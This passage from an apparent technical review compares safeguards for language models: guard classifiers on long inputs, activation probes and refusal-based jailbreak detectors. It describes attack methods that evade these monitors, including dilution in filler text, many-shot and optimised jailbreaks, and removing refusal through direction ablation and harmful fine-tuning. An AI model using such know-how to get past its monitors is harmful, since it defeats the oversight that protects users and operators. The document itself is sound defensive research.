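The second repair changes how the guard computes attention. Chen and colleagues had already found the attention heads that most consistently favour harmful text over filler. In those heads only, they divide every relevance score by a temperature τ between 0 and 1:

weight of token j = exp(scoreⱼ / τ) / Σₖ exp(scoreₖ / τ)

Dividing attention scores by a temperature below 1 widens the gaps between them. For example, if each token of a 50-token request scores 2 higher than the filler in a 32,000-token input, the request receives about 1% of the attention at a temperature of 1. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the gap to 4 and raises the request's share to 8%, and a temperature of 0.3 raises it to 55%.

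The team tried temperatures from 0.1 to 0.7 on the top 1%, 5% or 10% of heads. Lower temperatures sharpen attention more, but this sometimes made detection worse. With 10% of heads, a temperature of 0.1 gave a lower F1 than 0.5 at every length, and on 256-word inputs it did worse than no repair. Extreme sharpening probably puts nearly all the attention on the few highest-scoring tokens, some of which will be filler.

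Finding the right heads requires examples in which the position of the harmful text is known. Once the heads are found, the operator no longer needs such examples but still needs access to the guard's internals. Splitting the input, by contrast, works with any guard that accepts text.

### Choosing settings by length

The best piece size and temperature vary with the length of the input, so the team built a routing table for each guard and each repair. Each table has 16 cells, one for prompts and one for answers at each of eight lengths. Each cell holds the setting, which can be "no repair", that had the highest F1 on 70% of the test material. The team tested the tables on the remaining 30%.

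In use, the guard first judges the whole input. If it doesn't flag the input, the system looks up the cell for that length and type of text and runs the guard again with that cell's stored setting.

Routing adds little to splitting. Averaged over five tests, the guards scored 61.8 without repair, 82.2 with the best single splitting setting and 83.6 with the full routing table. An operator could use one piece size for all inputs and keep most of the gain.

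### Gains and computing costs

The table gives means for the six guards with routing. The team made the long answers and reasoning traces by adding Wikipedia passages to shorter texts. All figures are percentages, and F1 is also on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Test and measure | No repair | Splitting | Sharpening | False positive rate, no repair | False positive rate, splitting | False positive rate, sharpening |
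|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needles in filler, F1 | 64.9 | 82.0 | 76.4 | 16.9 | 29.4 | 21.9 |
| Many-shot jailbreaks, recall | 73.6 | 100.0 | 79.8 | No harmless inputs | No harmless inputs | No harmless inputs |
| NINJA attacks, recall | 65.0 | 81.3 | 75.2 | No harmless inputs | No harmless inputs | No harmless inputs |
| Long answers, F1 | 51.8 | 78.5 | 71.4 | 26.3 | 31.5 | 20.4 |
| Long reasoning traces, F1 | 53.6 | 76.0 | 68.8 | 24.9 | 23.7 | 15.8 |

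Splitting raises scores by 21.8 points on average and sharpening by 12.6, although these averages mix F1 with recall. On the longest inputs, at 32,768 words, the best single splitting setting raised mean F1 from 40.2 to 78.1, compared with 56.2 for the best sharpening setting.

Splitting added about 40 points to each of the two Nemotron guards, but it added only 1.8 to Qwen3Guard in strict mode and took 0.1 from PolyGuard, both of which already performed fairly well on long inputs. Part of the improvement in the weaker guards comes from fixing unreadable outputs. YuFeng-XGuard's recall on many-shot jailbreaks rose from 10.6% to 100%, mostly because it could again produce verdicts that the scoring program could read. This increase accounts for almost four fifths of its average gain.

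Replacing the guard may work as well as repairing it. Without any repair, Qwen3Guard averaged 87.2 over the five tests, higher than any of the other five guards did even with splitting. But it still missed two thirds of the harmful texts at 32,768 words, so switching to a better guard would not be enough for an operator who expects inputs that long.

Chen and colleagues measure computation by the number of tokens the guard processes, relative to one ordinary call. Splitting uses 1.44 times as many tokens at 256 words and 2.94 times as many at 32,768. Sharpening uses 1.48 and 1.76 times as many at those lengths. Both methods use more tokens than an ordinary call because the guard processes most inputs twice, and splitting also repeats the guard's instructions with every piece. The ratio for sharpening probably rises with length because the guard flags fewer long inputs on the first pass, so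 more of them need a second.

### How splitting multiplies false alarms

Every extra piece gives the guard another chance to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags a harmless piece with probability p, and its errors are independent, the probability that it flags a harmless input of N pieces is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

An input of 32,000 words splits into 125 pieces of 256 words. With a false positive rate of 1% per piece, the guard would flag 1 − 0.99¹²⁵ of harmless inputs, or about 71.5%. To keep the false positive rate for whole inputs at 1%, it could wrongly flag only one harmless piece in about 12,400.

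Errors in real documents aren't independent. A guard that misclassifies one page of a chemistry textbook will probably misclassify others, so its false alarms would be concentrated in fewer documents and the share of documents wrongly flagged would be below 71.5%. The next table shows the false positive rates that Chen and colleagues measured, averaged over the six guards.

| Input length | Pieces of 64 words | 128 words | 256 words | 512 words |
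|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 words | 21.8% | 17.8% | 14.2% | 14.2% |
| 4,096 words | 44.3% | 35.2% | 27.8% | 22.2% |
| 32,768 words | 75.5% | 57.7% | 45.4% | 34.9% |

The rate of 14.2% for a single piece is high because each harmless input contains a text from a safety test, and many of these texts are meant to look alarming. The other pieces of a long input contain only filler. If the errors are independent, a rate of 45.4% with 128 pieces means the guards wrongly flag roughly 0.4% of the filler pieces.

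This figure is favourable because the team had removed every Wikipedia passage that any of several guards flagged. Splitting would probably cause more false alarms on ordinary company documents or chat histories, which have not been filtered this way, since each piece of filler could trigger one.

False alarms depend on the length of the pieces as well as their number. An input cut into 64 pieces is wrongly flagged 44.3% of the time when the pieces have 64 words and 34.9% when they have 512. Short pieces may separate an alarming passage from the context that shows it to be harmless, such as a heading that identifies a scam email as an example for staff training. Splitting also removes harmless surrounding text, which She and colleagues found makes guards more likely to label an input "safe". Removing that text would raise both recall and false alarms.

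F1 obscures much of the increase in false alarms. Unsafe inputs make up 58% of the main test, so a detector that flagged everything would score 73.3. When inputs were split into 64-word pieces, the guards flagged three quarters of the harmless inputs at the longest length but still scored 76.1, compared with 40.2 without splitting. The routing table's settings are also chosen by F1, so they produce false alarms that an operator with few attacks in their traffic would not accept.

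If one long input in 1,000 is an attack, the rise in the false-alarm rate from 16.9% to 29.4% would add about 125,000 false alarms for every 1,000 attacks. Ordinary inputs contain fewer alarming passages than the test inputs, so the real number should be lower, but the test can't show how much lower.

The many-shot and NINJA tests cannot measure false alarms because they contain only attacks, so a detector that flagged every input would score 100% on both. Chen and colleagues also repeated the main experiment with other kinds of filler, but they report only F1 for the repairs in those tests. With real conversations as filler, splitting raised F1 from 47.0 to 71.0. Half of those inputs were harmless, so flagging everything would have scored 66.7. The F1 of 80.0 with computer code as filler is more convincing.

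The repairs lowered the false positive rate in three places, even though the second reading can only add flags. The likely explanation is again unreadable outputs, which count as false alarms on harmless texts. When a repaired guard returns a clear "safe" instead, that false alarm disappears.

Operators could limit false alarms by requiring a higher unsafe score to flag a piece when an input has many pieces, or by sending flagged inputs to a slower, more accurate classifier. Chen and colleagues did not test either method.

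### Meaning spread over several pieces

A guard that reads a long input in separate pieces can't connect them. Whether "how would I make it at home?" is a harmful question depends on what "it" refers to, which may be many pages earlier. Combining the verdicts doesn't help, because a set of "safe" labels doesn't show how the pieces relate. Overlapping the pieces helps only when the related passages are close enough to fit in one piece.

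Any guard with a smaller reading window than the model it protects leaves part of a long input unchecked, as Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) show in *Prompt Overflow*. *HaloGuard 1.0* reports that most guards have windows of 1,024 or 2,048 tokens, while the Gemini models accept about a million.

Its developers suggest running the overlapping check asynchronously, which avoids delaying the answer. The check can help identify abusive accounts, but it can't stop an answer that reaches the user before the check finishes. A guard with a longer window, or one that reads summaries of all the pieces together, could connect distant passages. But long windows bring back dilution, and summaries may omit the detail that matters.

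### Combining a probe's scores

Probes avoid the context-window mismatch because they read the activations of the protected model, which processes the whole input. The activations at each token contain some information from earlier tokens, but the probe still has to combine thousands of activations or scores into one verdict.

On short texts, using only the last token's activations can work best. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) compares several methods on texts of at most 512 tokens from 20 compliance domains. The mean AUROC was 0.952 for the last token, 0.885 for the maximum over tokens and 0.853 for the average over tokens. The last token comes after all the others, so its activations can summarize the text.

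That summary can lose a harmful request when a jailbreak surrounds it with other instructions. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained last-token probes for three open models on plainly harmful and harmless prompts, then tested them on harmful requests not used in training, both plain and inside published jailbreak templates. The study measured false alarms on XSTest, a collection of harmless prompts with alarming words.

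| Result | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests caught | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Jailbreaks caught | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| XSTest prompts wrongly flagged | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

Larger probes did not reliably help. Making the probe's internal layer 16 times as wide raised recall on jailbreaks by 5.8 points for Llama but lowered it by 7.9 for OLMo.

Doda then applied the same probes at every token. In 279 of the 696 missed jailbreaks, he could locate the original request word for word, and in all 279 the probe's score was above the threshold somewhere within the request. For Llama, the highest score within the request averaged 0.998, but the score at the last token, which the detector had used, averaged 0.174.

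Taking the maximum score over all tokens flagged every jailbreak on all three models. It also flagged every XSTest prompt, because even harmless prompts contained at least one token that scored above the threshold.

### Following the score along the prompt

A more successful method looks at the sequence of activations. Doda reduced the activations at each token to 64 numbers and fitted two hidden Markov models, which describe a sequence as movement between a few unobserved states. One learned from plainly harmful prompts and the other from harmless ones. For a new prompt z of T tokens, the score measures which of the two explains the sequence better:

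s = (1/T) × [log p(z | harmful) − log p(z | harmless)]

This recovered about 90% to 95% of the jailbreaks the last-token probes had missed and wrongly flagged only 6% to 15% of the XSTest prompts. Doda set the threshold using only the plain training prompts, so he did not tune it to the jailbreaks.

These results don't yet show that the method works on long inputs. XSTest prompts average about eight words, so they provide little evidence about false alarms on long harmless documents. Within XSTest, longer prompts tended to get higher scores, with rank correlations between 0.30 and 0.48. Because the formula divides by T, a short harmful passage in a very long document would contribute little to the score, as in an ordinary average. Doda presents the method as a diagnostic tool and does not recommend it as a finished detector.

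### Probes on inputs of a million tokens

Attention probes and averaging probes missed most attacks in inputs close to Gemini's length limit, so Kramár and colleagues also tried methods that depend on the highest-scoring part of the input.

One takes the maximum over single tokens. A multi-head version has several sets of weights, finds the highest-scoring token for each and adds the results. Another keeps a moving average, in which each new token's score counts for half and the previous average for the other half, and takes its highest value. The probe the team selected for further experiments computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest:

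score = maxₜ [ Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ ], with j running over the ten tokens that end at t

Here vⱼ is the score of token j and αⱼ is its attention weight. Suppose all tokens have equal weight, harmless tokens score −1, and each token in a ten-token harmful phrase scores 3. In a million-token input containing the phrase, the overall average stays at almost exactly −1, but the highest average over a ten-token window reaches 3. Without the phrase, a single harmless token that happened to score 3 would still raise the maximum over tokens to 3, but it would raise the highest window average only to −0.6.

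| Probe | Missed attacks, short | Missed attacks, very long | False alarms, very long | Missed attacks, escalating conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum of a moving average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% |
| Attention probe, switched to maximum over tokens | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% | 2.7% |
| Maximum over tokens, 20 heads | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% | 20.9% |
| Maximum over ten-token windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% |
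| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% |

Taking the maximum score over all tokens fails for much the same reason as splitting. If one harmless token in a million scored above the threshold and errors were independent, 59% of harmless 900,000-token inputs would cause a false alarm. The team also set its thresholds on short prompts. A higher threshold for long inputs might reduce false alarms without missing many more attacks, but the published error rates don't show whether it would.

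Using ten-token windows with a probe trained only on short prompts removes most of the isolated high scores and still catches nearly all the attacks. Training an attention probe on long inputs gave similar results but cost 22 times as much, because the activations for so many tokens don't fit in the memory of the processors used for training.

The selected probe still missed about a quarter of the attacks in conversations that escalate gradually, twice as many as Gemini 2.5 Flash missed when acting as judge. The probe's windows let it find a short harmful passage, but they help less when the harm emerges from a whole conversation, even though the activations carry some earlier context.

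In the team's combined system, a probe classifies the clear cases and a larger language model handles the uncertain ones. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the second stage, the system had a slightly lower weighted error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the computing cost. The error bars overlap, so the saving is better established than the gain in accuracy. All the main tests concern cyber-attack requests, and the probes read only the user's input.

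No method of combining scores is best for every task. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) studies false statements in model answers. On one model, the maximum beat the average by 8.1 AUROC points with a limit of 256 tokens and by 12.1 points with a limit of 1,024. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that attention-weighted averages did worse than plain ones on model answers. A probe that uses attention weights also has to learn which tokens matter, which is harder when one label is rare in the training data.

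Probes that depend on a few tokens can also end up detecting little more than keywords. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes probes that flagged discussions of game strategy because of individual alarming words. The paper's own method uses more of the surrounding text and correctly did not flag those examples.

### Probes that read the answer

A detector can also read the answer as the model writes it. In *Align in Depth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that harmful answers became harder to recognize from the activations of ordinary safety-trained models as the answers grew longer. They used three jailbreak methods to produce harmful answers, then used the same jailbreak wording with harmless requests to produce comparable harmless ones. They tested how well a separate linear classifier for each layer and token position could tell the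 two apart.

The classifiers became less accurate at later positions once the answers reached their substantive content, which began after about 16 tokens with one jailbreak method and about 187 with another. The harmless answers followed the same jailbreak format, so the format alone can't explain the earlier success. If the answers varied in length, the classifiers for later positions had fewer examples to learn from, which could explain part of the decline.

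For a probe that reads answers, the weaker signal in late tokens is a separate problem from dilution. An average over a long answer would include many of these tokens, and the last token could be among the least informative. A probe that keeps the strongest evidence from earlier in the answer should be less affected, although the study did not test one.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues instead trained the protected model to keep harmful and harmless activations apart as the answer proceeds. The later layers then separated the two better, but output quality fell slightly. On a test of ordinary requests, Llama 3's score fell from 30.1% to 29.6%, and about 0.5% of its responses contained nonsensical tokens. The training also changes the activations that probes read, so the operator would have to retest any existing probe.

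## Which detectors depend on the protected model's willingness to refuse?

Some detectors check whether the protected model shows signs of refusing a prompt. They don't need a separate guard model, and several don't need examples of jailbreaks. But if a change to the model's weights makes it refuse less, these detectors may lose the signal they measure at the time the operator most needs them.

### How refusal training becomes weaker

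Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, can undo refusal training. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples made a model accept harmful requests. One of these works, by Qi and colleagues, found that fine-tuning can also weaken refusal unintentionally, for example when the training data is harmless.

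A model fine-tuned to accept unsafe requests in one area may also behave unsafely in others. Zhao and colleagues suggest this happens because the model represents refusal in nearly the same way for every kind of harm.

Removing the refusal direction is another way to weaken a model's safety training. Wang and colleagues removed it temporarily, from the activations, to compare languages. Arditi and colleagues removed it permanently by changing the weights, and the model's other abilities did not suffer.

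Fine-tuning and direction removal may affect a detector differently. Fine-tuning might change what the model writes but leave the internal signs of refusal in place, whereas removing the direction deletes part of the activations.

### Similarity to refusal words

HiddenDetect looks for refusal words in the model's activations before the model writes anything. Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025) designed it for models that accept images as well as text, but it also works on text alone.

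The team first collected the model's replies to harmful prompts and listed common refusal words such as "sorry", "unable" and "cannot". They then converted the activations at the last token of each prompt into a score for every word in the model's vocabulary, which is what the model itself does at its final layer to choose the next word. If a refusal word was among the top five at any layer, they added it to the list. The finished list becomes a vector r, with a 1 for each refusal word and a 0 for every other word. For a new prompt, the detector computes the similarity at each layer l:

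Fₗ = cos(hₗ, r)

Here hₗ is the list of word scores at layer l. The detector computes the area under the curve of these similarities over a range of layers and flags the prompt if that area exceeds a threshold. To choose the range, the team compared a few safe and unsafe prompts and looked for layers that separated them better than the final layer did.

If a weakened model no longer moves towards words like "sorry", Fₗ should be lower on harmful prompts and the detector should miss more of them. But the detector mostly reads middle and late layers. A model that has stopped refusing could still have refusal words among its top candidates in its middle layers and suppress them later, in which case the detector would still work.

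Jailbreaks cause a mild form of this problem even in models with intact safety training. Jiang and colleagues found that the refusal signal was weaker for jailbreaks than for direct requests and peaked in later layers. Attacks succeeded more often when the peak came later. The prompts that Zhang and colleagues optimised against HiddenDetect, described earlier, worked by suppressing this signal directly.

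### Refusal loss and gradients

Gradient Cuff measures how sharply the model's tendency to refuse changes when the prompt changes slightly. It computes a refusal loss, f, from how often the model refuses a prompt across several sampled answers. It then shifts the numbers that represent the prompt by a small distance μ in a random direction u and estimates the slope:

slope ≈ [f(x + μu) − f(x)] / μ

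Zhang and colleagues set μ to 0.02, and their detector samples ten answers for each of ten random directions. It combines the slopes into an estimated gradient and flags the prompt if the size of that gradient exceeds 100.

As a simplified example, let f be the share of answers that are refusals. If a small shift turns one of ten answers into a refusal, f changes by 0.1 and the slope in that direction is 5. In a model that never refuses, f is always zero, so every slope is zero and the gradient test lets every prompt through. Of the refusal-based detectors here, Gradient Cuff and the noise method described below have the clearest reason to fail on such a model.

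The prediction for GradSafe is less certain. GradSafe pairs the prompt with the compliant reply "Sure" and computes gradients, which show how the model's weights must change to make that reply more likely. In a model with intact safety training, harmful prompts require similar changes to certain safety-critical weights. GradSafe's score is the average cosine similarity between a new prompt's gradients on those weights and the reference gradients, and the usual threshold is 0.25.

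If the model already answers harmful requests with "Sure", its weights need little change to produce that answer, and harmful prompts may no longer share a distinctive gradient pattern. But GradSafe compares gradients by cosine similarity, which ignores their size, so it could still work if the gradients became much smaller but kept pointing in similar directions.

### Adding noise until the model refuses

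Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection*, start from the observation that attackers usually need many attempts to find a working jailbreak. Most nearby versions of the prompt still lead to a refusal, so slightly changing a working jailbreak should often make it fail. The same kind of change should not make the model refuse a harmless prompt, since the model had no reason to refuse it in the first place.

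Their detector adds noise to the embedding of a single token, the list of numbers that represents the token before the first layer. It then lets the model answer and checks for a refusal. If any noise it tries within a fixed search budget produces one, it labels the original prompt a jailbreak:

flag x if the model refuses x + δ for at least one δ tried

As the noise δ gets stronger, it alternates between causing a refusal and having no effect, until it is so strong that the model produces gibberish. Finding suitable noise therefore takes more than increasing its strength. In tests of where to add the noise, the last token of the prompt worked best.

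To speed up the search, the team examined about 1,000 cases where noise had triggered a refusal. In most of them, the disturbed embedding was close to one of a few "anchor" tokens, such as "aquarium" in Qwen2.5. The detector therefore tries four steps towards each anchor token before adding random noise.

The next table shows the share of successful jailbreaks that the detector caught. GCG adds an optimised string of characters to the request, PAIR has another model rewrite the request until it works, and AutoDAN-Turbo combines several strategies that adapt to the target.

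| Protected model | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | False alarms on ordinary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 100% | 100% | 68% | 1–2% |
| Vicuna-13B | 99% | 100% | 65% | 0–1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 87% | 52% | 0% |

The result for PAIR on Llama 2 is hard to interpret because PAIR never succeeded against Llama 2 in the team's main test. The false alarm rates come from tests on general instructions, not on harmless prompts with alarming words. A model inclined to refuse such prompts could easily do so once noise is added.

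In a model that never refuses, no noise can produce a refusal, so recall and false alarms should both fall to zero. If a model refuses only somewhat less often, the detector should need more searches. Lin and colleagues' data only partly support this. The detector needed the fewest searches on Llama 2, an average of 2.65 to reach its final detection rate, and GCG also succeeded least often on undefended Llama 2 (3% of requests). But the detector needed 10.50 searches on Vicuna and 18.00 on Qwen2.5, although GCG succeeded far more often on Vicuna (80%) than on Qwen2.5 (19%). The models also differ in size and training, and the team did not weaken any of them to isolate the effect of refusal.

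A second experiment suggests a way to detect jailbreaks without relying on the weakened model's refusals. The team searched for noise on one model, converted the disturbed embeddings back into words, and sent the altered prompts to another model. This caught 71% of PAIR jailbreaks on GPT-4.1 and 83% on Gemini 2.5. The last step still depends on the second model refusing, but an operator could keep an intact copy of the original model and use it only for detection. This would require running an extra model.

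### Neighbours across the layers

Zhang and colleagues' detector, Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK), does not check directly for refusal. It compares a prompt with 800 benign and 800 harmful reference prompts at every layer:

1. Take the activations at the last token of the prompt.
2. Sort all the reference prompts by their distance from it.
3. Find the ten nearest benign references and average their positions in the list.

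The prompt's trajectory is the sequence of averages, one per layer. A standard anomaly detector learns what benign trajectories look like and flags any prompt with an unusual trajectory. In the team's examples, jailbreaks tended to be close to harmful references in the middle layers and move towards benign ones in later layers.

If a prompt's ten nearest references are all benign, their positions are 1 to 10 and their average is 5.5. If 200 harmful references are closer than any benign one, the ten nearest benign references have an average position of 205.5. If weakening the model mixed the harmful and benign references completely, about every second neighbour would be benign, and every prompt would have an average near 11, whether or not it was a jailbreak.

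MTK should therefore still work if the weakened model's activations differ between harmful and harmless prompts, but it should fail if they differed only because the original model refused the harmful prompts and answered the harmless ones.

MTK wrongly flagged only 2% of harmless prompts with alarming words, but Zhang and colleagues had excluded every such prompt that the model refused, which suggests that refusal matters to some extent. They argue that no detector that uses a model's internal mechanisms could label the excluded prompts benign, because the model already treats them as harmful. Experiments by Zhao and colleagues, described below, contradict that claim.

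### Llama 2 and Vicuna as a natural comparison

Zhang and colleagues ran several detectors on Llama-2-7B-chat and Vicuna-7B against ten kinds of jailbreak. Both models started from the same base model, but Vicuna received less safety training, so comparing them is a rough substitute for running each detector on one model before and after weakening it. The table gives the average AUROC. SelfDefend is a useful control because it uses a separate model, GPT-3.5, to judge the text, so it does not depend on either protected model.

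| Detector | Signal | Llama-2-chat | Vicuna | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | Similarity to refusal words | 0.776 | 0.895 | +0.119 |
| Gradient Cuff | Slope of the refusal loss | 0.647 | 0.668 | +0.021 |
| GradSafe | Gradients for a compliant reply | 0.813 | 0.380 | −0.433 |
| SmoothLLM | Answers to altered copies | 0.558 | 0.578 | +0.020 |
| MTK | Neighbours across layers | 0.940 | 0.923 | −0.017 |
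| SelfDefend | Text, read by GPT-3.5 | 0.848 | 0.855 | +0.007 |

Only GradSafe does much worse on Vicuna than on Llama 2. If less refusal always harmed these detectors, all except SelfDefend, and perhaps MTK, should do worse. HiddenDetect improves on eight of the ten attacks, is unchanged on one and gets worse on one. Gradient Cuff and SmoothLLM were already close to chance on Llama 2, so they had little room to get worse.

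A simple loss of signal doesn't explain GradSafe's result either. Its score of 0.380 is below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so it usually scored benign prompts higher than jailbreaks. In the tests by Jiang and colleagues, it averaged between 0.721 and 0.798 on three vision-language models. The low score may therefore come partly from Vicuna itself or from how the team applied GradSafe to it.

Other differences between the models could also explain these results. Vicuna never had the same refusal training as Llama-2-chat, so it is not a weakened copy of that model. The two use different chat formats, and attacks that optimise a prompt against a specific model produce different prompts for each. An attack on a more permissive model may need less disguise, which would make it easier to detect. SelfDefend's nearly constant score is some evidence against a large difference in the prompts, although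 a text classifier may not detect the changes that affect activations. HiddenDetect used layers 16 to 29 on both models, and that range may suit Vicuna better.

Vicuna also still refuses many openly harmful requests, so the comparison can't show how detectors perform on a model that refuses almost nothing, as can happen after harmful fine-tuning.

### Two positions in the prompt

A model could represent a request as harmful and still answer it. Zhao and colleagues tested whether three open models (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B) represent harmfulness separately from refusal.

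Chat models receive each request inside a template that puts special markers before and after the user's text. The team compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole input, after the closing markers. Activations at either position can reflect the whole request.

Leaving out the closing markers made the models refuse openly harmful requests less often, even though their weights were unchanged. The refusal rate fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2.

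To find out what each position represents, the team first averaged the activations of harmful requests that the model refused and of harmless requests that it accepted. They then looked at harmful requests that it accepted and harmless ones that it refused. Only these mistakes can show whether a position represents harmfulness or refusal, because the two coincide in all other cases.

At the last token of the instruction, accepted harmful requests were closer to the other harmful requests, and refused harmless requests were closer to the other harmless ones. At the last token of the whole input, requests grouped by whether the model accepted or refused them, so accepted harmful requests resembled accepted harmless ones. In Llama 2, this grouping by behaviour appeared only in the later layers.

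The team turned the grouping at the last instruction token into a harmfulness score, which they call the model's "belief" of harmfulness:

Δ = (1/L) × Σₗ [cos(hₗ, harmful centreₗ) − cos(hₗ, harmless centreₗ)]

Here hₗ is the activation at layer l, L is the number of layers, and each centre is the average activation of one group of example requests. If a request has a similarity of 0.62 to the harmful centre and 0.55 to the harmless one at some layer, that layer contributes 0.07 to the sum. A positive average across layers means the request is closer to the harmful group. Applying the same formula at the last input token, with centres for refused and accepted requests, gives a refusal score.

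The harmfulness direction is the harmful centre minus the harmless centre, and the refusal direction is the refused centre minus the accepted centre. In Llama 2, their cosine similarity is only about 0.1.

### The reversed question

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to a model's activations can make it refuse a harmless request. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction at its best layer caused refusals 94% of the time, and adding the refusal direction at its best layer caused them every time. The harmfulness direction caused refusals much less often in the other two models. Refusals alone therefore can't show whether the two directions do different things.

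The team solved this by adding a question after the request, asking whether the prompt could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if the prompt could cause harm and "No" if it could not. Judging a request harmful therefore leads to a word of agreement, while "No", which resembles a refusal, marks the request as harmless. If the two directions had the same meaning, adding either one should change the answer in the same way.

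| Request | Change to the activations | Usual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | None | No |
| Harmless | Add the harmfulness direction | Certainly |
| Harmless | Add the refusal direction | No |
| Harmful | None | Certainly |
| Harmful | Subtract the harmfulness direction | No |
| Harmful | Subtract the refusal direction | Certainly |

Changing activations along the harmfulness direction changed the model's judgement of the request, while changing them along the refusal direction mostly made the model more or less likely to use words of refusal. This is stronger evidence than the grouping of activations because the team changed the activations and observed the effect on the answer.

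However, the comparison wasn't perfectly matched. The team added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to every token because it had little effect otherwise. They also adapted the question's wording to each model, since these small models sometimes answered the original request instead.

### Latent Guard

If a model represents harmfulness and refusal separately, a detector can measure harmfulness without relying on refusal. Latent Guard does this by flagging a prompt when its harmfulness score Δ is above zero. Zhao and colleagues calculated the centres used for this score from only 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples.

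They compared it with Llama Guard 3 on prompts that each protected model had handled wrongly. The table shows the share that each detector classified correctly. The "refused harmless" prompts are harmless but contain alarming words, so a mistake there is a false alarm. In the other columns, a mistake is a missed harmful prompt.

| Protected model | Detector | Optimised suffix | Persuasion | Jailbreak template | Refused harmless | Accepted harmful |
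|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Llama Guard 3 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 76.0% | 84.4% | 45.5% |
| Llama 2 | Latent Guard | 100.0% | 41.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.9% |
| Llama 3 | Llama Guard 3 | 99.2% | 6.8% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 37.3% |
| Llama 3 | Latent Guard | 91.0% | 65.0% | 100.0% | 78.5% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2 | Llama Guard 3 | 97.8% | 17.8% | 91.4% | 50.0% | 59.4% |
| Qwen2 | Latent Guard | 100.0% | 75.0% | 53.5% | 91.6% | 54.6% |

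Latent Guard did better in 11 of the 15 comparisons, tied in one and lost in three. It lost on optimised suffixes in Llama 3, and on jailbreak templates and harmful requests that the model had accepted in Qwen2. It also let through at least 78.5% of the harmless prompts that the models had refused, including all of those refused by Llama 2. So a detector can use a model's activations to recognise a prompt as harmless even when the model refuses it.

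Suffixes and templates mainly lowered the refusal score and often left the harmfulness score positive. Persuasion, which presents the request as education or research, sometimes made the harmfulness score negative, and Latent Guard can't catch those prompts without a different threshold or different examples.

Latent Guard also did worse than Llama Guard 3 on material unlike its examples. On ToxicChat, a collection of real user prompts, Llama Guard 3 caught 47.2% of the unsafe prompts and passed 92.6% of the safe ones. Latent Guard with Qwen2 caught 34.0% of the unsafe prompts and passed 80.1% of the safe ones, and its results with Llama 3 were similar. With Llama 2 it caught 72.7% of the unsafe prompts but wrongly flagged almost two thirds of the safe ones.

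On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, Latent Guard with Qwen2 caught 20.0% to 50.9% of the unsafe texts, depending on the category. Adding a small number of examples from the dataset, such as 50 sexual texts, raised this to 83.3% to 94.7%. These figures cover only unsafe texts, so they don't show how many more false alarms the added examples caused.

The harmfulness direction differs between kinds of harm, while the refusal direction is nearly the same for all of them. In Qwen2, subtracting the direction for hate, harassment and violence from requests of that kind made the model answer "No" to the reversed question every time. Subtracting the direction for political campaigning from the same requests did so only 32% of the time. A detector that reads harmfulness may therefore need examples of each kind of harm it is meant to catch, while one that reads refusal may need fewer examples.

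### What fine-tuning did to the two signals

Zhao and colleagues then deliberately weakened a model. They subtracted the refusal direction while the model processed harmful requests, which made it comply, and collected its answers. They fine-tuned the model on 50 to 400 of these request-answer pairs, then tested it on harmful requests that were not in the training data.

The model began to accept the new harmful requests, but their average harmfulness score hardly changed, even with the largest training set. Latent Guard uses this score, so it should still flag most of these requests. This is the most direct evidence here that a detector can keep working after the protected model stops refusing.

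The refusal signal also survived fine-tuning better than expected. The team took the fine-tuned model's average activations at the last input token for harmful requests it now accepted, and subtracted the average for harmless requests it accepted. The difference still worked as a refusal direction, because adding it to the activations for harmless requests produced high refusal rates. Its effect weakened only slightly as the number of training examples grew.

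Some detectors based on refusal may still work after a model stops refusing. The fine-tuned model apparently still produced activations associated with refusal when it received harmful requests, even though it no longer refused them. A detector that reads those activations, as HiddenDetect does, might still work. Gradient Cuff and the noise method of Lin and colleagues are less likely to benefit from these activations, because they count refusals in the model's actual answers.

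The experiment doesn't establish that HiddenDetect is safe from fine-tuning. HiddenDetect calculated a new direction from the fine-tuned model, so the results don't show whether a detector built before fine-tuning would still flag the same prompts at the same threshold. This separate problem also affects trained probes. HiddenDetect also compares activations with a list of refusal words, but did not test whether those words still scored highly after fine-tuning.

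Removing the refusal direction from the weights should affect the refusal and harmfulness signals more unequally than fine-tuning did. A detector that measures the position of activations along the refusal direction would lose its signal, because the removal is designed to eliminate it. The harmfulness direction should lose very little. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions is 0.1, so removing the refusal direction takes away only about 0.1², or 1%, of the harmfulness direction's squared length. This calculation ignores any effect on later layers, and Zhao and colleagues did not test it.

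The fine-tuning result comes from three old models with only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the researchers warn that their findings may not apply to larger ones. Each model was also fine-tuned on its own answers, generated with its refusal direction suppressed, so it may have learned to ignore refusal without changing much else. Training on harmful answers from another source, or on far more examples, could alter the harmfulness signal too.

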